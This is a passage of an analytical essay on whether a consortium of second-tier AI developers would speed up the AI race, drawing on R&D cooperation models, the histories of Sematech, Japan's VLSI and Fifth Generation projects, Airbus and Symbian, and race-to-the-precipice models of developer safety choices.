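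Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers founded in 1987, dealt with this partly by charging compulsory dues. Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a floor of $1 million and a cap of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). The US government paid about half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with Sematech's help also had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. Early access to an open AI model could give companies a similar reason to join. But AI moves so fast that a wait of even a few months might annoy the developers whose support an open model needs.

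### When cooperation increases research

Members that cooperate may spend more or less on research than they would separately. The standard analysis is d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In their model, two firms that sell the same product first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce.

The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output. Without research, each unit costs *A* to make. If firm 1 does an amount *x*₁ of research, it lowers its own unit cost by *x*₁ and its rival's by *βx*₁. The spillover *β* runs from 0, where the rival learns nothing, to 1, where the rival benefits as much as firm 1. The research costs *γx*₁²/2, so each further reduction in unit cost is more expensive than the last.

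To solve the model, start with production. Given unit costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, each firm picks its most profitable output in response to the other's, and firm 1 ends up making (*a* − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂)/3*b*. Write *M* for the demand margin *a* − *A*, the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the starting cost. Putting in the effects of research gives firm 1's output:

*q*₁ = [*M* + (2 − *β*)*x*₁ + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*

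Its profit is *bq*₁² − *γx*₁²/2. A firm deciding alone adds research until the last unit brings in exactly as much as it costs. Since both firms are alike, they choose the same amount *x*, which satisfies 2(2 − *β*)[*M* + (1 + *β*)*x*]/9*b* = *γx*. Solving for *x* gives:

*x* apart = (2 − *β*)*M* / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)]

If the firms set their research together to maximise joint profit, but still compete in selling, each also counts what its research does to the other. That effect is proportional to 2*β* − 1. Adding it to the 2 − *β* in the firm's own calculation gives 1 + *β*, so the answer becomes:

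*x* together = (1 + *β*)*M* / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²]

The two formulas are the same except that the one for cooperation has 1 + *β* where the other has 2 − *β*. Cooperation therefore raises research when 1 + *β* exceeds 2 − *β*, that is, when the spillover *β* is greater than one half.

A firm that does research gives its rival some free knowledge but also becomes a tougher competitor. When this spillover is large, the free knowledge matters more, so two firms acting separately do less research than would be best for them jointly, and an agreement to cooperate raises the amount. When the spillover is small, each firm's research mostly takes business from the other, so cooperating firms agree to do less.

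The table uses a demand margin of 9, a slope *b* of 1 and a research cost *γ* of 2. The last column adds a firm's own research to what it gains from its partner's. The starting cost *A* must be at least 7.2 so that the unit cost isn't negative in any row.

| Spillover | How firms set research budgets | Research by each firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Apart | 2.37 | 2.84 |
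| 0.2 | Together | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | Apart | 1.58 | 2.84 |
| 0.8 | Together | 2.81 | 5.06 |
| 1 | Apart | 1.29 | 2.57 |
| 1 | Together | 3.60 | 7.20 |

At a spillover of 0.8, cooperation raises each firm's research by 78 per cent. At 0.2 it cuts research by 40 per cent.

A consortium can also change the spillover. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1990), a correction to the first paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that members of an agreement learn more from each other than outsiders do, and that fully integrated laboratories would have a spillover of 1. They also expect larger spillovers from basic research than from applied development, and from standardised products than from specialised ones.

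Suppose two secretive firms with a spillover of 0.2 join a consortium and share most of what they learn, which raises the spillover to 0.8. If they also agree on budgets, each firm's research rises from 2.37 to 2.81 and the fall in unit costs nearly doubles from 2.84. If each still sets its own budget, research drops to 1.58 and costs still fall by 2.84, so the firms spend less but make no more progress. The match is exact only because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from one half, but the problem is general. Flamm and Wang explain in *SEMATECH Revisited* that, of all the arrangements in this family of models, a joint venture produces the least useful research when each firm chooses its own contribution and the most when the firms agree on budgets.

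At a spillover of 0.8, two firms that coordinate output as well as research do even more research, 3.40 each, because they keep more of the profit from it. But together they sell 7.56 units, compared with 9.38 when they cooperate only on research.

The model fits second-tier AI firms imperfectly. Its two firms make up the whole market, while a consortium's members also compete with the leaders. When one member improves, some of its new customers will come from OpenAI or Google rather than from fellow members. The improvement would then harm fellow members less than in the model, so cooperation would be more likely to increase research. The model also treats research as a way to cut costs, whereas a better AI model may win customers by doing things that no rival can do at any price.

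### What happened to research spending at Sematech

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations for Sematech. If the consortium committed members to research they would otherwise have left to others, their research spending should have risen, though by no more than their dues of 1 per cent of sales. If it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work, their spending should have fallen.

They collected accounts from 71 American semiconductor companies for 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's 14 founding and early members, and compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members. They controlled for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes in each year, a company's age and its research spending the year before.

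Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales, relative to what members would otherwise have spent. Members' average still rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales after 1988, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. Members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of research spending by all firms in the sample. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly saved money by sharing research.

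The study has serious problems. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found that the published results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets were swapped. One reported fall of 1.04 points should have been about 0.01. Many companies in the sample were also poor comparisons for Sematech's members. Only 11 of the 71 made a broad range of chips, as all six members did, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

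Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Their estimates were imprecise and depended on which companies and years they included, but they thought membership had probably reduced research spending somewhat.

They disagree with Irwin and Klenow about what a fall in research spending means. Firms that coordinate their research may spend less on it when spillovers are small, as in the d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model, so lower spending doesn't prove that sharing was the only cause. Sharing can also make new projects worthwhile. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting on a product of their own. If they split the cost of those projects, products that were too expensive to attempt may become profitable, and total research could rise.

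The difference between research and research spending matters for AI because, if a consortium lets its members learn just as much for $300 million less, they can put the savings into more chips, more safety work or dividends. The Sematech estimates can't show which they would choose. Irwin and Klenow also looked for an effect on productivity, but their results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

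### Japanese consortia and the value of choosing partners well

The evidence from Japan covers many more consortia and includes results as well as spending. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of that research.

The finding on spending is fragile. *Supplemental Materials for "Japanese Research Consortia"* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) estimates that from 1983 to 1989 each additional consortium was associated with 1.4 per cent more research spending. Comparing each company only with itself in other years reduces that figure to less than 0.1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Companies that join many consortia may be ones that spend heavily on research anyway. The gain in output is more robust. For a given level of research spending,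 each additional consortium was associated with 2.9 per cent more American patents across companies and 2.3 per cent more within the same company, though the second estimate is only borderline significant.

A later study, Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, used data on about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. The researchers could then count members' patents in those categories before, during and after each project and compare them with patents by similar companies that had stayed out.

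Some versions of the analysis showed large gains. In the strictest, which controlled for lasting differences between companies and between consortia, the gain, measured in patents, was around 5 per cent. Patents are a poor measure of AI capability, but for comparison, a leader whose compute quadruples every year adds 5 per cent to it in about 13 days.

The choice of partners made a clear difference. Consortia did better when members worked on similar technologies, because each could use what the others learned. They did worse when members sold competing products, although that result was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Consortia doing basic research did better than those doing applied research. Budget size mattered surprisingly little, which may mean that a consortium's design matters more than its funding, or only that the researchers couldn't measure spending accurately.

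Second-tier firms that all train general-purpose models would have a lot to learn from each other because they use very similar technology, but they would also compete for the same customers. Nvidia's coalition avoids some of that rivalry by including search, programming and image companies, which may have less to teach one another about building a base model.

Companies in Japanese consortia may also have held back discoveries. Before 1990, the government often required patents from joint research to go to the consortium rather than the company that made the discovery. Members' advantage in patenting levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then rose sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited until the project ended so they could claim the patents themselves. The delay might also reflect the time companies needed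 to turn joint research into their own inventions. An AI consortium could face a similar problem if engineers save their best ideas for their employer's next model.

Companies often ran their own parallel programme when a joint technology looked commercially promising, according to interviews with the firms. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a model in which firms do joint and independent research at the same time, and each makes the other more productive. Joint work takes up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total, and more when spillovers are larger. If AI firms behave in the same way, a good shared AI model would encourage members to invest more in their own models too.

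## Did earlier technology consortia catch up, and did their rivals speed up?

A consortium can speed up a race even if its members never catch up, because its rivals may work faster or form a consortium of their own. The chip industry is the best historical test. Japanese firms pooled research in the 1970s to catch IBM, American firms did the same in the 1980s to catch the Japanese, and Japanese firms copied the American arrangement in the 1990s. Three other cases, in aircraft, phone software and an earlier wave of AI research, ended quite differently.

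### Japan's VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

In the mid-1970s, Japanese computer makers were well behind IBM. They expected the next generation of computers to depend on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts huge numbers of transistors on a single chip. In Shimura's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, Shoji Tanaka, a professor who campaigned for a national effort, recalls that Japan was only starting to produce memory chips of about a thousand bits when news arrived from the United States of chips that would hold a million.

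*From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) describes a more specific fear, prompted by a rumour that IBM would release a "future system" built on VLSI chips by 1980 at the latest. IBM had cancelled its Future Systems project in 1975, so the Japanese firms were partly trying to match a machine that never appeared.

In 1971 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had already pushed six computer makers into three pairs to compete with IBM's latest machines, but the partners kept competing with each other. This time Japan's ruling party insisted on a joint laboratory as a condition of public funding. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba accepted reluctantly, then argued for about six months over where to put it.

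The project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, 43 per cent of it from interest-free government loans. About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies, worked on basic technology in the joint laboratory. The companies did the applied work in two separate groups, whose laboratories exchanged little information. Only 16 per cent of the project's more than a thousand patent applications were for joint inventions by researchers from different companies.

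Japan did close the gap. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory, believed that Japanese chip technology had caught up with IBM's by 1980 and had passed it in using electron beams to draw circuits. He was hardly a neutral judge, but by the mid-1980s Japanese firms had also overtaken American ones in the memory chip market, according to *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998). American companies that made chips for sale had the whole US market for dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of a computer, in 1975 and 5 per cent of it in 1986, according to the Cato Institute.

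The VLSI project probably deserves only part of the credit. Its spending, including the companies' own group laboratories, averaged $72 million a year, two or three times what the five companies might otherwise have spent on chip research. But Bell Laboratories alone was reportedly spending $117 million on VLSI, and the head of Texas Instruments said his company could afford $72 million a year by itself. Japan's state telephone company also ran its own chip projects at the time.

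Japanese firms were also much better at running factories. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese plants in the late 1980s produced two to three times as many wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) as American plants with the same equipment. Better research on electron beams can't explain that difference.

Some of the American decline had nothing to do with Japanese technology. Computer sales slowed around the world between 1984 and 1986, just as chip makers were opening new factories, and the price of memory fell by 70 per cent in a year. In *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, a study for the US Congress, Webre (1990) attributes most of the fall in American production in those years to weak demand. Several American firms may also have left the memory business because they could earn more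 from microprocessors.

### The American answer

American companies did not form a consortium when the VLSI project began or when it ended. Some profited from the project, which by one estimate spent between a quarter and a third of its money on manufacturing and test equipment bought in the United States. IBM's representatives visited the joint laboratory three times. Other American chip makers complained that the project was a disguised trade barrier and that keeping its patents for members was unfair. In January 1980 MITI agreed to license the patents to American companies.

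According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the complaints grew into a wider dispute over what Americans called "targeting", the Japanese government's support for chosen industries. American firms took legal action, then obtained a trade agreement in 1986. Sematech, the American consortium, followed in 1987, seven years after the VLSI project had ended and after most of Sematech's founders had abandoned DRAM. This sequence suggests that lost sales alarmed American firms more than the Japanese consortium itself did.

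Flamm and Wang think the Japanese example helped inspire Sematech's cooperative structure, since observers in both countries believed that the VLSI project had greatly improved Japanese technology. American officials had also begun to treat the decline of the chip industry as a threat to national security, so the government's half of Sematech's budget came from the Defense Department. The lawyer Clark McFadden, who introduced Moore's talk, doubted that the companies would have formed Sematech without the government. Its involvement made most of them feel that staying out was too risky.

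Sematech's 14 members produced about 80 per cent of American chips. They planned at first to run joint production lines using memory designs from IBM and AT&T. But some members expected to receive next-generation technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. Members were also reluctant to show competitors the production methods that gave them an advantage.

Sematech made more progress once it turned to its members' equipment suppliers. Irwin and Klenow report that spending on projects with equipment makers rose in two years from less than $30 million to about $130 million, over half of the 1991 budget. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium now gave cash to suppliers instead of developing better manufacturing processes. The rest found it easier to improve the tools they all bought than to share the methods they competed on. Second-tier AI firms,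 which also guard their best methods, might start with shared software and tests.

Most members considered Sematech worth the money. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, while contributing about $17 million a year. Federal support totaled about $850 million and ended in 1996, after which the companies increased their own contributions.

### Why the American chip makers recovered

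American producers' market share fell from 60 per cent in 1975 to less than 50 per cent in 1985, according to the Cato Institute. It fell further before it recovered. Sales figures published by Ham and colleagues imply that by 1995 American firms had about 42 per cent of the world market for integrated circuits and Japanese firms about 36 per cent. The United States was ahead of Japan again, but still below its 1975 share.

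Irwin and Klenow gave more credit to a falling dollar and trade agreements than to Sematech, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*. When the dollar falls against the yen, American chips become cheaper for foreign customers and Japanese chips become more expensive for Americans, even if neither country's technology has changed.

The effect of the trade agreement is harder to judge. It set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, and Webre reports that DRAM prices in the United States tripled overnight. But few American firms still made DRAM. The higher prices hurt American computer makers and made the Japanese chip industry profitable again. The agreement may have helped American firms more by opening the Japanese market. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* describes its target of a 20 per cent share of that market for foreign chips within five years.

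Competition had also changed. American firms did well in microprocessors, which Sematech did not design, and Samsung and other South Korean companies took much of the memory business from Japan. By 1995 South Korean and Taiwanese firms together had about 15 per cent of the market for integrated circuits.

The best evidence in Sematech's favour comes from manufacturing equipment, where it spent most of its later budget. Moore said the American share of that market began to recover around the time Sematech's work started to take effect. The timing alone doesn't show that Sematech caused the recovery, and the dollar's exchange rate could have helped equipment makers too.

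Sematech excluded foreign-owned firms, but its members still worked with Japanese competitors. In 1989 Texas Instruments and Hitachi began selling each other's memory chips, and Motorola extended an agreement to exchange technology with Toshiba, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress*. A member could therefore help the consortium catch up with Japan while also helping a Japanese company sell more.

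### How the whole industry came to move faster

From 1992, Sematech's explicit goal was to cut the time between generations of chip manufacturing technology from about three years to two. Its main tool was the roadmap, a shared plan of which technologies the next chips would need and when each had to be ready. Companies could use it to see which technology was likely to cause a delay and do more research on it.

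The industry reached the next generation of chips a year earlier than its 1994 roadmap had predicted, and the 1997 roadmap shortened the interval between generations from three years to two. Each generation roughly doubled the number of transistors that fit in a given area, so six years of progress now meant about an eightfold increase instead of a fourfold one.

Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, also calculates that the price of microprocessors of a given quality fell by 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. He credits the roadmap with part of the acceleration but accepts that growing competition would have had a similar effect. Flamm was judging a policy he had helped to make, as he had been one of the officials who encouraged Sematech to admit foreign companies.

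Japan responded again in 1996, when ten Japanese chip makers formed Selete, a consortium inspired partly by Sematech, which had itself been partly inspired by the VLSI project. But by then Japan and the United States both wanted to move to larger wafers. Ham and colleagues estimated that developing the new tools would cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous change. Selete and a Sematech subsidiary with European, South Korean and Taiwanese members agreed on common standards, so suppliers would have to work with two systems for carrying wafers instead of the previous ten. The national roadmap became an international one, covering all the major producers.

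A catch-up consortium had therefore helped to create a forum in which nearly the whole industry planned its pace together, but this did not lead to restraint. According to Flamm, there were repeated calls to slow down, because factories and research had become so expensive that a longer cycle would have been more profitable. Nobody acted on them, because each firm expected its rivals to keep to the two-year cycle and feared that they would reach the market first with better chips.

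The comparison with AI is imperfect, since the chip makers wanted to slow down for profit and had built the roadmap to go faster. Governments would also probably have objected if nearly all producers had agreed to delay better chips. But the firms shared a timetable and knew much about one another's plans, and this was not enough to overcome the incentive to hurry.

### Airbus against Boeing

Airbus closed a larger gap than the chip makers did, but it took nearly thirty years. French and German manufacturers founded it in 1970, when American companies dominated the market for large airliners, and Spanish and British firms joined later. Each company built parts of the same aircraft, and Airbus sold the finished planes. From 1999 it won about half of the market for aircraft with more than 100 seats. It became a single company in 2001.

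European governments provided much of Airbus's money. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, found that after a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited subsidies, aircraft prices rose about as much as they would have if manufacturers' costs had risen by 5 per cent. Subsidies had apparently made planes cheaper, so good engineering and pooled work don't fully explain Airbus's success. European officials replied that Boeing's military and space contracts were a hidden subsidy.

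As Airbus took its customers, Boeing first responded by pressing American trade officials to act against the subsidies, and the 1992 agreement followed. Boeing's largest American competitor, McDonnell Douglas, declined as Airbus grew, and Boeing bought it in 1997. Cuts in military spending after the Cold War also encouraged that merger. The consortium's success and the merger left the market with two large competitors, Boeing and Airbus, which sold one family of aircraft on behalf of several countries.

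Boeing did not copy everything Airbus did. When Airbus planned the A380, a very large airliner, Irwin and Pavcnik estimated that it could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the market for long-range wide-body aircraft from Boeing's 747. They expected it to take even more from Airbus's existing planes. Boeing decided not to build an entirely new aircraft of that size and developed the smaller 787 instead.

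Boeing was in more of a hurry in 2011 than it had been ten years earlier. In December 2010 Airbus had offered its popular A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but it chose the quicker course of fitting new engines to its old 737. Two of the resulting 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation later named the pressure to compete with the new A320 among the causes. Airbus was no longer a consortium or a follower by then, so the episode is evidence about competition between close rivals, although the original consortium had created Boeing's close rival.

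### Symbian, an alliance that fell apart

Nokia, Ericsson, Motorola and the British company Psion founded Symbian in 1998 to develop a common operating system for phones. *Evolving an Open Ecosystem* reports that nearly 450 million phones used Symbian between 2000 and 2010, more than any other smartphone system of the period. The members became followers only after 2007, when customers and software developers began moving to Apple's iPhone and then to phones running Google's Android.

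Nokia and other phone makers began their attempt to catch up in 2008, when Nokia agreed to buy Symbian for about $410 million. Nokia hired most of the engineers and gave the code to a non-profit foundation. Other phone makers and outside programmers were supposed to improve different parts and share the results. But Samsung and Sony Ericsson were selling few Symbian phones, and in the autumn of 2010 both said they had no further plans to use it. *Is Symbian dead?* (2010) counts the Japanese operator DoCoMo as the only major user left besides Nokia.

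West and Wood (2014), in *Evolving an Open Ecosystem*, blame Symbian's failure on divided leadership and its dependence on its customers, especially Nokia. That fits the history, but any group might have struggled to adapt software designed for keypads to touchscreens. Samsung and Sony Ericsson may also have left because their Symbian phones sold badly, in which case the alliance collapsed partly because it had fallen behind.

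There is little sign that Apple or Google had to speed up because of the Symbian Foundation. Google had organised its own alliance, the Open Handset Alliance, which it announced in November 2007. The alliance offered phone makers a free operating system, and Samsung and Motorola were among its first members. Google paid for most of the development and controlled the main version, so the phone makers didn't have to agree on a design. They caught up in software but came to depend on Google.

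With Nvidia in charge, the Nemotron Coalition looks more like Android than Symbian. That might spare it the quarrels Symbian had, but it could also mean that members catch up without gaining any say over how fast the shared technology develops.

### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 MITI started a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Japan's large computer makers lent researchers to a central institute, which designed machines that used many processors at once to draw conclusions from logical rules. Sakakibara explains that MITI modelled the organisation on the VLSI project but wanted it to produce original technology, whereas the VLSI researchers had been trying to match IBM. That made success harder to plan for, because there was no existing machine to match.

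The project cost about $400 million and produced working prototypes, but businesses had little use for them. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special machines lost much of their advantage, and most of the software that companies wanted ran only on ordinary ones. In 1992 MITI gave the project's software away.

Foreign rivals responded long before anyone knew the outcome. Within about two years, American computer and chip companies founded a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and the US Defense Department announced a programme in advanced computing and AI that it expected to cost about $1 billion over ten years. Britain and the European Community also launched large research programmes.

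The VLSI project's success helps explain why rivals responded to this one so much sooner. US congressional subcommittees held hearings on Japanese cooperative research, and *The Market and Beyond* (1990) treats their conclusions as a good summary of foreign beliefs about MITI's projects. Rivals could reason that if one such project had apparently won Japan the memory market, another might win it the computer market.

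Americans may also have used Japan to justify spending they already wanted. Researchers had been seeking money for AI, the armed forces wanted smarter weapons, and smaller computer companies were worried about IBM as well as Japan. Even so, the episode shows that an ambitious announcement can provoke rivals to form their own consortium before they have lost any sales. The reaction didn't last, and the Defense Department, disappointed with its own programme, cut its AI spending before the end of the decade.

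### How far these cases apply to AI

None of these contests carried a risk of shared catastrophe. When chip makers shortened their cycle from three years to two, they risked wasting money on factories, and their customers got better chips sooner. The history can therefore help predict whether a consortium will speed up its rivals, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the extra speed would be harmful. The 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two crashes, comes closest to the danger people fear from AI, but Airbus did not suffer for Boeing's mistake. A serious failure in a very capable AI system might hurt rival developers along with everyone else, which would give those rivals a reason for restraint that chip makers never had.

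Public money shaped most of the cases. MITI and Japan's ruling party could make five hostile companies share a laboratory because the companies wanted the loans. Nvidia has no comparable leverage over the members of its coalition, which is one reason to expect less from the coalition. But subsidies also brought governments into disputes between companies, and much of the response to the VLSI project and Airbus consisted of trade complaints. A privately funded AI consortium is less likely to provoke another country, though that could change if governments come to regard "sovereign AI" the way American officials regarded memory chips.

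Earlier consortia also worked on much longer timescales. The VLSI project ran for four years, its American counterpart, Sematech, arrived seven years after it ended, and Airbus needed decades to catch up. Strong second-tier AI firms are only three to six months behind the leaders, and the Nemotron Coalition will need about a year to produce its first joint model. By the time rivals had organised a counter-consortium, the technology it was meant to match could be out of date. Today's leaders also have less need for a consortium. Sematech's founders pooled their research because they thought no single company could develop the manufacturing technology they needed, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each train a frontier model alone. If a rival consortium worries them, they can bring forward their next release.

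## Do developers take more risk when a follower gets closer?

In the simplest model of an AI race, a follower that closes most of the gap makes the leader take much more risk. If the follower then pulls well ahead, the risk falls again. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced this model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and most later work builds on it. The effect is weaker in models that allow for luck, repeated choices or several dangerous developers, and in one of them catching up makes a race safer under some conditions.

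### Why the leader's safety depends on its head start

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

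A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the gap by taking more risk. Winning is therefore worth almost *s* − *D* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to stay behind if:

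(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the second team's choice, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. When *D* is smaller than *e*, these choices make the two teams' scores equal, so the leader would lose if it chose any more safety.

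### A consortium that comes close, and one that overtakes

Let *e* be 0.5, and let three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. The gap between the top two is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.2 and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The second team could beat that score only with a safety level below 0.4, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.4 to it. Staying second is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, so it has no reason to undercut the leader.

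If the two followers form a consortium with a capability of 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. If the consortium instead reaches 1.4, it becomes the leader with a head start of 0.4, and the winner's safety level returns to 0.8. If only the team at 0.5 joins smaller firms and reaches 0.58, it is still third, so the leader's safety level doesn't change.

| Consortium's capability | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
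|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, without the second team | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, the worst outcome is a consortium that exactly catches up with the leaders, which is what a catch-up consortium aims to do. Pooling compute is also unlikely to put second-tier firms far ahead of the leaders. If one company were well ahead of everyone else, the model would be a serious argument against helping its followers.

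In late 2026, however, no company is alone in front. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were one point apart on Artificial Analysis's October index. If a second leader in the example had a capability of 0.98, the winner's safety would already be 0.04, and a consortium at 0.9 would not change it unless it overtook at least one of the two leaders.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less risk. Their reasoning applies to teams whose capabilities are random. With *n* teams spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *μ*, the average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so fewer teams means a larger gap. But the effect also depends on which teams merge. If the leader and the second team in the example merged, they would be at least 0.5 ahead of the third, far enough to choose complete safety. A catch-up consortium, which leaves out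 the leader, is the kind of merger most likely to shrink the gap.

The leader also takes less risk when enmity is lower. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad relative to winning. Suppose all the teams pledge half their profits to causes whose gain they regard as one-fifth as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2. This requires the leader to take part, so a profit-sharing deal among only the members of a catch-up consortium would not have this effect.

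A consortium might also develop tools that reduce how much safety work slows teams down. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead. If every team has the tools and they halve the speed lost to safety work, the leader's safety level doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If only the consortium has them, the leader's level falls to 0.13. The consortium can now win while taking less risk, which makes winning more attractive to it and forces the leader to go faster. In this model, a consortium that cares about safety should give its tools to the leader.

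### When teams know only their own strength

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. Each team believes that every rival is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. A team with capability *c* chooses:

*s* = *c*/*K*, where *K* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1)

As before, the level can't exceed 1. To check the formula, suppose all the rivals follow it and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. The team makes its own victory slightly more dangerous, at a cost proportional to its chance of winning, (*c*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹. It also overtakes rivals that were just ahead, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s* more than a loss. The cost and the gain balance when:

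*c* = (*n* − 1) × *e* × (*c*/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

This gives *K* − 1 = *e*(*n* − 1), as the formula requires.

With three teams and *e* at 0.5, *K* is 2 and a leader with capability 1.0 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the two followers merge, *K* falls to 1.5 and the leader raises its safety level to 0.67, because it knows only that it has one fewer rival. When the leader could see its rivals' capabilities, the same merger cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2.

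The formula's result is probably too optimistic because it assumes that every team's capability comes from the same range, whether or not the team is pooling resources. Firms announce their consortia, and a leader that heard about one would expect a stronger rival and have reason to cut its own safety precautions.

Adding teams can raise or lower the risk, as the table shows for *e* at 0.5. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

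| What teams know | Maximum capability *μ* | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Only their own capability | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams always raises risk when teams know everyone's capability, but it can lower risk when they know only their own and skill matters a lot. In the second case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

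Pooling therefore has opposing effects on risk. With fewer rivals, a team of any given strength takes more care. But there are also fewer chances for a very strong team to emerge, although a consortium that makes its members stronger would offset that.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), because none has a particular reason to take more risk.

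### Luck, and knowing how strong a rival is

In real research, the better-placed team sometimes loses, so Emery-Xu and colleagues replace certain victory with a probability of winning. A competitor whose score is *k* higher than its only rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is very large, the higher score always wins and the leader's safety is *D*/*e* again.

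When the race involves some luck, even two equally capable rivals don't abandon safety altogether. Each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. If *e* is 0.5, each chooses 0.4 when *m* is 10 and complete safety when *m* is 4 or less. The next table gives the model's solution for a leader with one follower, first 0.4 behind and then 0.1 behind.

| How decisive a lead is | Risk with the follower 0.4 behind | Risk with the follower 0.1 behind |
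|---|---|---|
| The higher score always wins | 20% | 80% |
| *m* = 10: a score 0.1 higher wins 73% of the time | 29% | 58% |
| *m* = 5: a score 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time | 6% | 19% |

A follower getting closer still makes the race two or three times as dangerous, but the total risk is much lower when luck matters a lot. At *m* = 10, the risk with a distant follower is higher than in the original model because the less careful follower sometimes wins.

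Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in a new field and more decisive when developers improve a technology they already understand. A consortium that copies proven methods is probably in a fairly decisive race, where the leader has more reason to react to the consortium.

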